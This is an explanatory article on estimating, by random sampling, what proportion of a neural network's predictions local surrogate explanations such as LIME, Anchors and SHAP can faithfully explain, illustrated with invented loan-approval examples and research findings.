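# Estimating what share of a neural network's predictions can be explained, by sampling its inputs

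## Local explanations and the question of how many predictions they cover

A local explanation of a neural network is a simple model, such as a short rule or a linear formula, that approximates the network's behaviour near one input. People use these approximations because the network itself consists of thousands or billions of numerical weights, set by training on example data, which nobody can read as reasons. Each local explanation accounts for one prediction and perhaps a few similar ones. A bank that buys a network, or a regulator who inspects it, also wants to know what share of the inputs it will receive can be explained well enough. They can estimate this share, the explained proportion, by drawing many inputs at random, fitting and testing an explanation at each, and counting how many pass.

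### Networks, inputs and queries

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained network as a mathematical function. The function takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a score, which a threshold turns into a decision. For a loan network, the features might be the applicant's credit score, income and requested amount. The network's score might be an estimated chance of repayment, with approval for anything above 0.8. This description leaves out the network's layers and training, which sampling procedures don't need either. They need only queries, each of which is one run of the network on a chosen input. Someone with query access can submit any application, real or invented, and get the result without seeing the weights.

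The input space is the set of all inputs the network could receive. It is large even for the loan network. Credit scores on the American FICO scale run from 300 to 850, which makes 551 values; with 200 levels of income and 400 possible loan amounts, there are 551 × 200 × 400 = 44,080,000 different applications. A computer could run the network on all of them, but image networks have too many possible inputs for this. A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 784 features, and the number of such pictures has 1,889 digits. Networks for photographs take far larger inputs. Samek and colleagues give 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels for VGG-16, a well-known image classifier.

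Nearly all of those possible pictures are meaningless static, and most of the 44 million applications will never reach the bank, so a share of "all inputs" would mostly describe cases that never occur. The assessor wants a share weighted by the data distribution, which is the probability of each input in the network's actual use. Nobody knows this distribution exactly, so in practice assessors approximate it with a file of past applications. The choice of file matters because the same network could have quite different explained proportions among the customers of a rural credit union and those of an online lender.

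### Surrogates and fidelity

The simple model that imitates the network is called a surrogate. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, give linear models, decision trees and rules as examples (a decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer). A tree with three questions cannot reproduce a complicated network everywhere, so the surrogate is only required to match the network near the input being explained. A local explanation consists of the surrogate and the region where it should match the network. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) similarly describes a low-complexity model that approximates a black box with high fidelity on a "suitable region" of the input space, which leaves whoever sets up the test considerable freedom in choosing the region.

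Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's over a stated set of inputs. It doesn't measure whether those outputs are correct. If a loan network wrongly predicts default for a group of reliable borrowers, a surrogate that makes the same wrong predictions has perfect fidelity on that group. For this reason, Burger (2026) distinguishes fidelity from real-world accuracy in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*.

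The phrase "over a stated set of inputs" matters as much, because the measured error of a surrogate can depend on where one checks it. Burger trained a small network on an artificial problem with two features and picked 50 points at which the network was almost undecided between its two answers. Around each point, Burger fitted a surrogate that outputs a probability, then compared its outputs with the network's on fresh points nearby. The mean squared difference was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood. In the innermost zone, right around the point being explained, it was 0.1094, about twice as large. Simple surrogates are hard to fit around undecided points, so the gap may well be smaller for ordinary inputs.

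A global explanation, by contrast, describes the network over its entire input space. One approach is to fit a single surrogate model to the network over that whole space. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, object that a simple model cannot fully capture a complex one, and that its users will draw wrong conclusions because they cannot tell where it is faithful. Samek and colleagues describe another global approach, which is to search for the input that produces the highest score. The result is a prototype, such as an ideal borrower, which is little help to somebody whose application fell just short. Local explanations avoid both problems because each covers only part of the input space. The explained proportion describes the whole network, but it is calculated from local explanations and is not itself an explanation.

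### One applicant and the next

The loan case shows how little we can learn about a model's predictions overall from one good explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model that predicts which loans on Lending Club, an American lending website, will end in late payment or default. The model was a set of 400 decision trees rather than a neural network, but their method only queries the model, so it would work the same way on a network. For the loans, they searched for rules that keep the prediction the same in at least 95 per cent of cases when the other features vary. One rule was that a FICO score of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan". Another was that a score between 649 and 699, together with a loan of $5,400 to $10,000, leads to "good loan".

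The first rule explains the prediction well for an applicant with a score of 620. The next applicant has a score of 680 and wants $15,000, and neither rule applies. The first rule's success is not evidence that a short rule exists for this second person. A very low or very high credit score determines the prediction by itself. In between, the loan amount matters too, and for some applicants the prediction may depend on a combination of features that no short rule can express. Ribeiro and colleagues note that their examples explain the model on only part of the input space, and they expect predictions near the boundary between the two answers to need longer rules.

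A reader can at least see which inputs a rule covers, but not where a linear formula stops applying. In another of their examples, LIME, a widely used method that fits a linear formula around one input, explained a network's judgements of whether sentences were favourable or unfavourable. For a sentence containing "not bad", the formula gave "not" a positive influence. A reader who applied that to a second sentence would have been wrong, although each formula was accurate for its own sentence. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, note that local methods usually come with no guarantee of how widely an explanation applies, so users have to compute a new one for each case.

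Suppose a bank is choosing between two equally accurate loan networks, and each vendor demonstrates a clean rule for the applicant with the score of 620. The two demonstrations would look identical even if equally clean rules existed for 95% of applicants with the first network and only 40% with the second.

### Why a buyer or regulator would want a proportion

The bank may owe any of those applicants an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the resulting judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), says that such a customer can demand a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data were used in the decision and how, and that providing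 the algorithm is not enough. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation of Regulation B requires a creditor to disclose the principal reasons for denying an application.

Neither text mentions surrogates or percentages, and whether a close imitation of a model would satisfy a court is a separate legal question. But these duties apply to each refusal separately, so a lender needs to find out before deployment if it would have no usable explanation for, say, a third of its refusals.

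Regulators, by contrast, have to judge the model as a whole. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to conclude "yes, to a certain extent", with a threshold of acceptance that depends on the context. They suggest that guidelines may need to require financial institutions to set explainability standards for each relevant use. The explained proportion, which they do not propose, would be one way to state such a standard. A bank could require, say, that a tree of at most three levels explain 90 per cent of predictions on applicants like last year's.

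The same paper cites a British survey in which half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Such a firm may have no access to the weights, in which case it can only query the network. Zhang, Sun and Wang (2022), in *Which neural network makes more explainable decisions?*, asked how often and how easily one can explain the decisions of a network as a whole before it goes into use. In an article from Singapore Management University (SMU), Sun describes this as a buyer's problem, in which an organisation has reason to require a certain level of explainability and must choose among several networks.

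### The procedure in five steps

Methods for estimating the explained proportion differ in detail but follow these steps. The figures are invented and describe the loan network.

1. **Define "explained".** The assessor chooses the kind of surrogate and the largest one allowed, for instance a decision tree of at most three levels. The assessor also fixes the region around each input in which the tree must hold, and an error threshold, which is the rate of disagreement at or above which a prediction counts as unexplained. Here it is 5 per cent.
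2. **Draw inputs.** A program picks 1,000 applications at random from the bank's files. These are the outer samples, the inputs whose predictions need explaining.
3. **Fit an explanation at each.** Around every one of the 1,000 applications the program generates 500 similar ones, with a slightly different income or loan amount. It queries the network on all of them and fits a tree to the results.
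4. **Test it.** The program generates another 500 similar applications, queries the network again, and counts how often tree and network disagree. It needs new ones because the tree has already adapted to the first 500. (Burger worked the same way, with 3,000 points for fitting each surrogate and a separate 4,500 for testing it.) The applications in steps 3 and 4 are the inner samples.
5. **Report the share and its error.** If 780 of the 1,000 trees stay below the threshold, the estimate is 78 per cent. With 1,000 independent draws, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way.

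That comes to a million queries (1,000 × 1,000), plus the 1,000 for the original applications. An ordinary computer can run them quickly on a small loan network. If a vendor charges for each query, or the network is very large, the expense or computing time is a reason to draw fewer samples and accept a wider margin of error.

The 2.6 points account only for chance in which 1,000 applicants the program drew. They do not account for mistakes in step 4, where a tree with a true disagreement rate of 6 per cent can pass because its 500 test cases were easy. They also do not account for the error that arises if the past applicants on file no longer resemble present ones.

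### The network and the explainer

Much of the research that scores local explanations is used to evaluate the explainer, the program that produces them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, count the inputs at which an explanation fails and treat the count as a measure of how faithful the explainer is to the model. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that the size of the region over which an explanation holds could be used to compare explanation methods. A researcher ranking methods keeps the network fixed and changes the explainer, while an assessor measuring networks keeps the explainer and all its settings fixed and changes the network. The arithmetic can be the same in both cases, so it is easy to quote a result from one kind of study as though it came from the other.

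A local explanation depends partly on which inputs the explainer samples. Poyiadzi and colleagues compared how several explainers choose these inputs. LIME samples points around the input being explained and gives nearer ones more weight. GSLS first looks for the closest point at which the prediction changes, then samples around that point, so its surrogate learns from a different region of the model than LIME's. Poyiadzi and colleagues also applied LIME and KernelSHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory, to a randomly chosen record from a standard dataset. The two methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. This example shows that such conflicts happen with ordinary data and default settings, but not how common they are.

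The 78 per cent in the example therefore depends on the loan network, the use of three-level trees, the way similar applications are generated and the file of applicants. A pass is also stronger evidence than a failure. When a tree passes a sound test, a simple imitation of the network around that applicant exists, and anybody with query access can check it. When no tree passes, the network may be too complicated there, or the fitting program may have missed a tree that would have worked. A poor explainer therefore lowers the figure for reasons unrelated to the network. Using the same explainer on two networks removes only some of this difficulty, because three-level trees may suit one network's predictions better than the other's, and a different kind of surrogate could reverse their ranking.

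## Deciding when a prediction counts as explained

The 78 per cent in the loan example depends on what the assessor requires of a tree before counting a prediction as explained. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define one such requirement precisely, for networks that choose between two answers, such as "approve" and "refuse".

### Region, surrogate and local loss

In their notation, the region R contains the input x, and the surrogate g gives an answer for every input in R. To test the pair, imagine drawing fresh inputs from the data distribution and keeping those that land in R. The local loss at x is the share of these on which the surrogate g and the network f give different answers:

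local loss at x = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ lies in R ]

Take the applicant with a credit score of 680 who wants $15,000. Suppose the region contains everyone within 20 points and $2,000 of that application, and the bank has records for 400 such people. If a tree and the network disagree about 12 of them, the estimated local loss is 3 per cent.

The user then picks an error threshold γ between 0 and 1. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of inputs whose local loss is γ or more the explainability loss. The explained proportion is one minus that share:

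explained proportion = Pr[ local loss at x < γ ]

Under this definition, both the input x and the neighbours x′ that test its explanation are drawn from the data distribution, so the neighbours are people who might really apply. A program that instead creates neighbours by making small changes to an applicant's income measures how well the tree imitates the network on hypothetical applicants, which is a slightly different quantity. Burger leaves this choice to the assessor, since either kind of neighbour can suit a legitimate purpose, but wants it made before any scoring.

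The definition also compares only answers, so if the network approves everything that scores above 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same answer. For networks that output a number, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest using the mean squared difference. That figure is hard to judge by itself, so Burger compares it with the error of a constant guess. The resulting skill score is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one no better than the constant guess. The surrogates Burger fitted around nearly undecided points averaged 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood, but only 0.26 in the innermost zone.

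A constant guess is a useful comparison for yes-or-no answers too. If the network approves 97 per cent of the applicants in some region, the surrogate "approve everyone here" has a local loss of 3 per cent and passes a 5 per cent threshold. This is a valid explanation for a method like Anchors, where the information is in the rule that defines the region, but it is no use to someone who wants to know how income affects decisions within the region.

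### Counting failures instead of averaging the loss

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg decided against the simpler option of averaging the local loss over all inputs, because the average can be the same whether a few inputs have terrible explanations or many have mediocre ones.

Two loan networks can have the same average local loss, say 6 per cent, but different explained proportions. In the first, every applicant's tree disagrees with the network on 6 per cent of neighbours. In the second, 88 per cent of applicants have a perfect tree and the other 12 per cent have one that is wrong half the time. With γ at 10 per cent, the explained proportion is 100 per cent for the first network and 88 per cent for the second. A bank that owes each refused applicant an explanation needs to know that 12 per cent of applicants lack an accurate one.

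Real explainers do vary this much between inputs. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) scored LIME's surrogates against a classifier trained on credit data. The mean local fidelity was 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The mean alone does not determine how many borrowers had a usable explanation.

A threshold also has drawbacks. If γ is 10 per cent, a tree with a loss of 9.9 per cent passes and one with 10.1 per cent fails, though no user would notice the difference. Worse, the choice of γ can reverse a ranking. When γ is lowered to 5 per cent, the share explained falls from 100 per cent to zero for the first imaginary network but stays at 88 per cent for the second. The best protection is to report the proportion at several thresholds, or to plot explainability loss against γ. The plot also gives the average local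 loss, which is the area under the curve from 0 to 1.

Neither paper identifies a correct value of γ. Burger argues that no single value suits every case, because acceptable error depends on the application and the consequences of getting it wrong.

### Why the size of the region comes first

If the region around each input contains only that input, the surrogate only has to repeat the network's answer. Its local loss is then zero everywhere, and the explained proportion is 100 per cent for any network. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call such explanations worthless. If the region is instead the entire input space, the surrogate must imitate the whole network, and a surrogate that succeeds could replace the network.

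They therefore measure region size separately. The local mass is the probability that a fresh input from the data distribution falls in the region. The locality, λ, is the smallest local mass among all the explainer's regions. They don't treat either as a score, because it is unclear what the ideal size would be. (Locality also governs how much data an outsider needs to check an explainer.)

A network with a single feature shows how much the size matters. Its inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it gives one answer from 0.4 up to 0.5 and the other answer everywhere else. The explanation at each input is the claim that the network gives the same answer throughout a window extending a fixed distance to either side. Here γ is 0.1.

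With a half-width of 0.05, most windows are 0.1 wide. The window around 0.2 runs from 0.15 to 0.25, and the network gives the same answer throughout, so the local loss is zero. The window around 0.38 runs from 0.33 to 0.43, and the network gives the other answer in the last 0.03 of it, so the loss is 30 per cent. An explanation fails when at least a tenth of its window, a width of 0.01, lies on the wrong side of a boundary. This happens for inputs from 0.36 to 0.44 and from 0.46 to 0.54. These ranges make up 16 per cent of all inputs, so 84 per cent are explained.

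With a half-width of 0.2, the windows are 0.4 wide, and a tenth of that is 0.04. The window around 0.24 reaches 0.44, just far enough to fail, and every window from there up to the one around 0.66 also fails. These failures account for 42 per cent of inputs, so the explained proportion drops to 58 per cent although the network has not changed.

| Half-width of window | Local mass, away from the ends | Explained, γ = 0.05 | Explained, γ = 0.1 | Explained, γ = 0.2 |
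|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 96.4% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 82% | 84% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 54% | 58% | 66% |

In this example, changing γ fourfold moves the result by at most 12 points, while changing the window can move it by more than 40. The ends of the line cut some windows short. The window around 0 includes only its right half, so the locality is 0.05 for the 84 per cent figure and 0.2 for the 58 per cent figure.

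An explainer that sets its own regions could raise its score by shrinking them. Requiring a minimum local mass prevents this. The region used for testing can also differ from the one used for fitting. Laugel and colleagues fitted each surrogate first, then scored it within a ball around the explained input. For three inputs on an artificial problem, LIME's surrogates matched the classifier less well in small balls than in large ones.

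The definition also doesn't require the surrogate to agree with the network at x itself. In the same example, suppose the explainer chooses whichever constant answer fits most of the window, and γ is raised to 0.3. At a half-width of 0.2, the input 0.45 now passes, because only a quarter of its window disagrees with the majority answer. But the network gives 0.45 the minority answer, so the explanation contradicts the prediction it is meant to explain. An assessor can prevent this by requiring agreement at x, which takes at most one extra query. Burger also recommends checking the explained input separately, and found that the surrogate's and network's probabilities there differed by 0.19 on average for the 50 nearly undecided points.

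### What a passing explanation tells its user

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) discuss an explanation that only repeats the prediction. Such an explanation is perfectly faithful but useless, much like a region that contains one point. They then ask when a more substantial explanation lets its user rule anything out.

They show that a rule of the Anchors type can be uninformative. Suppose a rule holds for 95 per cent of the inputs it covers, and the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. For any finite set of other inputs, and any pattern of answers such a tree could give to them, some very deep tree gives exactly that pattern and still satisfies the rule 95 per cent of the time. The rule therefore excludes none of these patterns. It becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth,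 or if the rule holds without exception.

This matters for any threshold above zero, but less than it first appears to. Günther and colleagues consider which patterns of answers remain possible, not how probable they are. A rule with 5 per cent local loss still gives the right answer, on average, for 95 out of 100 applicants drawn at random from its region. It doesn't guarantee the right answer for a particular neighbour, such as a customer's brother with a similar income. The explained proportion likewise supports claims about shares of cases, not about individual cases.

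### Defining faithfulness by shared explanations

Some explainers never state a region. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) covers these explainers by defining an explanation as any property of the input that the explainer points to. In the paper's example, a network names the habitat in a photograph, and "contains a zebra" is the explanation for the answer "savannah".

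- **Consistency** requires that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Every picture for which the explainer returns "contains a zebra" should be labelled savannah.
- **Sufficiency** requires the same prediction wherever the explanation applies. Every picture that does contain a zebra should be labelled savannah, even if the explainer pointed to a baobab tree instead.

Local consistency at an input x is the probability that a random input with the same explanation as x also gets the same prediction. Local sufficiency at x is the probability that a random input to which x's explanation applies gets the same prediction as x. Dasgupta and colleagues average each measure over the data distribution to get a global score.

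They illustrate the difference with a census record of a 38-year-old man working in farming or fishing. The model, a set of boosted decision trees, predicts that he earns $50,000 or less. They ran Anchors on him twice, first with a loose precision setting and then with a strict one. The loose rule was also the explanation for 2,364 test records, and the model predicted a low income for all of them, so its consistency was perfect. But 7,438 records satisfied the rule, and the model predicted a low income for 7,049 of those, a sufficiency of 95 per cent. The strict rule added conditions, so it applied to only 1,690 records. The model predicted a low income for 1,655 of those, a sufficiency of 98 per cent.

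When the surrogate gives one answer throughout the region, as it does for these rules, local loss equals one minus local sufficiency. The loose rule has a local loss of 5.2 per cent and the strict rule 2.1 per cent. With γ at 5 per cent, the man's prediction counts as explained only under the strict setting, whose rule applies to less than a quarter as many people as the loose one.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write that local sufficiency corresponds directly to their local loss, but the two can differ for other surrogates. For example, a linear formula may predict approval on one side of its region and refusal on the other. It could match the network's predictions throughout the region, giving a local loss of zero, while only 60 per cent of the region shares x's answer. Dasgupta and colleagues mostly avoid this case by concentrating on consistency for methods such as LIME, whose formulas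 often have no stated region.

Consistency is the only one of these measures that suits SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, because it needs no region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave SHAP out because it is unclear what its region or surrogate would be. SHAP is perfectly consistent by construction. Its contributions add up to the model's output minus a fixed number, so inputs with identical contributions must have identical outputs.

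That perfect consistency means little, because long lists of decimals almost never repeat. An explainer that gives every input its own explanation is perfectly consistent, whatever else is wrong with it. In the one-feature example, no two inputs share a window, so consistency is 100 per cent at both half-widths, while the explained proportion is 84 per cent at one half-width and 58 per cent at the other. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that nobody can verify such explainers from samples. They construct two explainers that give the same explanations on every finite sample, although the true consistency and sufficiency are both 1 for the first and both 0.5 for the second.

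To be cautious, their estimator gives no credit to an explanation that appears only once. In a test on film reviews, an explainer that highlighted every word scored 0, although its true score is 1. Coarser explanations repeat more often. Keeping only the sign of each SHAP contribution raised the estimated consistency from 0.02 to 0.68 on the census data, but only from 0 to 0.02 on a heart-disease dataset. In both cases, the assessor is then scoring a cruder explanation than users receive.

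In the one-feature example, average sufficiency is 95 per cent for the narrow windows and 85 per cent for the wide ones. These figures are much higher than the corresponding explained proportions because inputs that fail the threshold still count partially towards the average. Local loss with a threshold is the better basis for a proportion if the explainer specifies its regions, with consistency as a fallback if it doesn't.

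### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

An assessor has to trade off region size, complexity and fidelity. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes this trade-off and calls region size "coverage", meaning how much of the input space the surrogate has to describe. But in the Anchors literature, coverage is the local mass of one rule, and in *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) it is the fraction of test cases with an acceptable local fit, which is close to the explained proportion. A vendor who quotes "90 per cent coverage" could mean any of these.

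Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on two interlocking crescents of points, drew balls of different sizes around one input, and fitted a linear surrogate to 2,000 points in each ball. The surrogate matched the network better as the ball shrank, until the improvement levelled off. The weight on one feature was positive in the largest ball and negative in the smaller ones, so the apparent direction of the feature's effect depended on the radius. Decision trees of unrestricted size matched the network well at every radius, and smaller balls needed smaller trees. On a diabetes dataset, linear surrogates tended to be more accurate and use fewer features as the ball shrank.

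In the one-feature example with wide windows (γ = 0.1), allowing the surrogate to change its answer at one cut point raises the explained proportion from 58 to 78 per cent. Allowing two cuts raises it to 100 per cent, but two cuts are enough to describe the entire network, so the explanation is no longer simpler than what it explains. The same thing happens in larger problems if nobody limits the size of the tree, since a copy of the network would be a perfect surrogate. The assessor therefore has to fix a complexity limit along with the region.

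Smaller regions help on average, but not at every input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a bound under which the average local error is no larger than the global error for the same complexity limit. For example, a single constant answer for the whole line from 0 to 1 is wrong for 10 per cent of inputs, but at the input 0.39 the loss is 25 per cent with the wide window and 40 per cent with the narrow one, because inputs across the nearby boundary make up more of the narrow window.

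High fidelity does not show which features matter, either, so a prediction can count as explained by two surrogates that rank different features first. Burger fitted LIME surrogates for 250 census records, then shuffled the feature values among the points used for fitting and fitted the surrogates again. The top-ranked feature changed in 20 per cent of cases, but average disagreement with the model barely changed (0.0064 before, 0.0066 after).

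Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend looking at a range of radii because they doubt that there is one right level of locality. An assessor can do this and still fix the region first, provided they fix the whole range and report every result. To measure the explained proportion, the assessor holds region and complexity constant and tests fidelity. They can also hold fidelity and complexity constant and look for the largest region in which the explanation works.

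### What to write down before measuring

Researchers who agree that explanations should be faithful still use tests that conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In one test for highlighted words, the evaluator keeps only those words and checks that the model's score stays high. In another, the evaluator deletes them and checks that the score falls. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "lifeless", highlighting only "dull" may pass the first test and fail the second, because "lifeless" is enough for the model to reach the same verdict.

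Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to choices about what an explanation claims, which comparisons bear on the claim, and how to combine the results. They argue that the setting should justify these choices, but that it often settles only some of them. For instance, the official interpretation of Regulation B gives lenders two example methods for finding the reasons behind a refusal. A lender may compare the applicant either with the average of all applicants or with those at or just above the pass mark.

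An assessor with query access can try dozens of settings in an afternoon and publish the most flattering. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments make it more important to record loss functions, metrics and decision thresholds in advance. The argument carries over directly. For the loan network, the record might read as follows, with invented figures:

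- **Inputs:** all complete applications from the past 12 months. The population can change the outcome. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP in the other.
- **Output:** the decision to approve or refuse, ignoring the score behind it.
- **Surrogate:** a decision tree of at most three levels, which must give the network's own decision for the applicant in question.
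- **Region:** applicants within 20 credit-score points and $2,000, widened where necessary until it holds at least 1 per cent of all applicants.
- **Test cases:** real applicants from the region whom the program did not use to fit the tree. If there are too few, the record states how the program generates more.
- **Error threshold:** 5 per cent, with results at 2 and 10 per cent alongside.
- **Explainer:** the fitting program, its version and all its settings. An applicant for whom it returns no tree counts as unexplained.

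The assessor may discover halfway through that 20 points was a poor choice, perhaps because the network's predictions for scores of 690 and 705 are quite different. Preregistration allows a second analysis with narrower regions, as long as the assessor labels it exploratory and reports the figure from the original settings next to the new one.

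## Fitting an explanation around one input and testing it

Once the settings are recorded, a program can start on the first applicant. The usual method for fitting a surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). According to *Green LIME* (2025), more than 1,000 articles had named LIME in their title, keywords or abstract by December 2024. Many modifications of LIME change how it samples, how wide a neighbourhood it uses or how many points it draws.

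### LIME step by step

1. **Perturb the input.** The program makes a few thousand altered copies. It deletes random words from a sentence, or greys out random patches of a photograph. For tables of numbers, as Laugel and colleagues describe, it draws new values from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the whole dataset.
2. **Query the network.** The program runs the network on every copy and records the output.
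3. **Weight the copies.** Copies close to the original count for more in the fit.
4. **Fit a sparse linear formula.** "Sparse" means that only a few features, say five, may have a weight other than zero.

The fit minimises a weighted sum of squared errors over all the copies z:

Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )², where π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here f(z) is the network's output, g(z) is the formula's, and D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original input x. The width σ determines how quickly the weight π falls with distance. Trying every set of five features would take too long, so LIME first runs the Lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. It then refits the formula using only the features with nonzero coefficients.

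Take the applicant with a credit score of 680, and suppose the program varies only that score. The network's output is an estimated chance of repayment, and the bank approves anything above 0.8. These are invented figures for five queries and two widths:

| Credit score | Network's output | Weight, σ = 10 | Weight, σ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 670 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
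| 680 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| 690 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 700 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

The scores lie evenly around 680, which keeps the arithmetic short. With σ = 10, the formula's value at 680 is the weighted average of the five outputs, 0.805. To get the slope, multiply each output by its weight and by its distance from 680 (negative for lower scores), add up the results, and divide by the sum of weight times distance squared. That gives 1.655 / 88.2 = 0.0188, so the surrogate is

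g = 0.805 + 0.0188 × (credit score − 680)

Ten more points of credit score raise the estimate by about 0.19. The formula gives the right decision for all five scores, but its output at 700 is 1.18, which cannot be a probability. When Burger ran LIME with its own sampling on census records, 18 per cent of the surrogates' outputs for real neighbours also fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a set of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. It took about ten minutes to explain a prediction from Inception, a large image network, so explaining 1,000 images would have taken about a week. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a network is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear formula. They suggested estimating the faithfulness of each explanation and showing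 it to the user.

### Choosing the width of the neighbourhood

With σ = 30, the same five queries give a different surrogate, 0.759 + 0.0144 × (credit score − 680). Its value for the applicant is 0.759, which means refusal, while the network approves. The wider neighbourhood gives more weight to the low outputs at 660 and 670, which lowers the line at 680, the point it should explain.

LIME's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. For 15 features that is 2.9 standard deviations, so a copy can differ a good deal from the applicant and still have a large weight. Laugel and colleagues saw the effect on an artificial problem with two crescents of points, where the classifier was a set of decision trees. Its boundary ran in a different direction near each of three inputs, but the formulas for those inputs had similar slopes, which followed the boundary's overall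 shape.

Narrowing the width doesn't always help, and the gain can be small. On credit data, Laugel and colleagues raised LIME's average local fidelity only from 0.67 to 0.70 by choosing the best width for the dataset. On a tennis dataset, the narrower width did slightly worse than the default. This is probably because LIME still draws its copies from the whole dataset. A narrow width then gives nearly all of them a weight close to zero, so the fit depends on the few near the input.

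Changing where the copies were drawn made more difference. When Laugel and colleagues sampled around the nearest point where the prediction changes, as GSLS does, the figure for the credit data rose to 0.85. This approach suits someone who wants to know what would change the decision. But for an applicant far from any such point, it describes a part of the input space that may contain nobody similar to them.

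### Why repeated runs give different explanations

LIME's explanation of a prediction can change when it draws new copies of the input, although Ribeiro and colleagues expected it to be fairly robust to this sampling noise because distant copies get little weight. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on the same prediction, made by a model of 500 decision trees trained on breast-cancer data. Each run drew 1,000 new copies and selected five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed from run to run.

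The random draw is the main cause. If two features are about equally useful to the formula, a slightly different set of copies can change which one the Lasso picks first, which affects its later picks. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) identifies another source of randomness in LIME's software for tables. The software sorts numbers into bands, such as incomes from $40,000 to $60,000, and samples a band. It then randomly draws an exact income from that band to query the network.

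Drawing more copies reduces the problem, but the number needed varies. For language models that classify film reviews, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) reports that with fewer than about 4,000 copies, small changes in the number of copies changed the explanations markedly.

S-LIME, a variant proposed by Zhou and colleagues, sets how many copies to draw as it runs. Before adding each feature, it compares the two best candidates and tests whether their order would probably hold in a fresh sample. If the test is inconclusive, it draws more copies and starts again. The number of copies needed grows with the square of the ratio between the required test statistic and the one obtained. For example, if 1,000 copies give a statistic of 0.8 and the chosen confidence level requires 1.645, the program needs about 1,000 × (1.645 / 0.8)² ≈ 4,200 copies. If two features matter exactly equally,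 no number of copies is enough, so Zhou and colleagues set a maximum.

Other variants reduce the randomness differently. *BayLIME* (2020) combines the new copies with prior beliefs about the weights, so a small sample affects the result less. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a method that avoids random sampling by using only the original training records. This method is stable, but it may approximate the network badly where there are few records. The simplest remedy is to fix the random seed so that every run uses the same copies. The result is then reproducible, but a different seed could still have produced a different explanation.

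Stability also doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. With enough sampled points, the best straight line through a sharply curved function comes out nearly the same every time, but it still fits poorly. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, repeats each LIME explanation ten times and treats near-identical results as a sign that the linear approximation works well, but they show only that the explanation is stable. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes a related property it calls regularity, meaning that similar inputs receive similar explanations.

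Instability may matter less for the explained proportion than for the people who receive the explanations. When Burger redrew the fitting samples for the 250 census records from the same pool of real neighbours, the top-ranked feature changed in 8 per cent of cases, but the average disagreement with the model stayed the same. If these had been loan refusals, the second run would have given about one person in twelve a different main reason, while the pass rate would probably have been about the same.

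### Lines, trees and hinges

In a linear formula, each feature has the same effect throughout the neighbourhood, whatever the values of the other features. The invented loan network doesn't fit this pattern even when only the credit score varies, because its output jumps between scores of 670 and 680 and is flat from 690. A tree can represent the jump with one split. It can also represent combinations, such as a loan amount that matters only for applicants with middling credit scores.

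*Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2019) replaces LIME's linear formula with a decision tree of limited depth. For one photograph, the Inception network gave "table lamp" a probability of 0.48, while the linear formula gave 0.63 and the tree gave 0.43. This is weak evidence because it covers a single image and measures the error only at the image itself. The comparison also favors the tree, because the program deepens it until that error is small enough.

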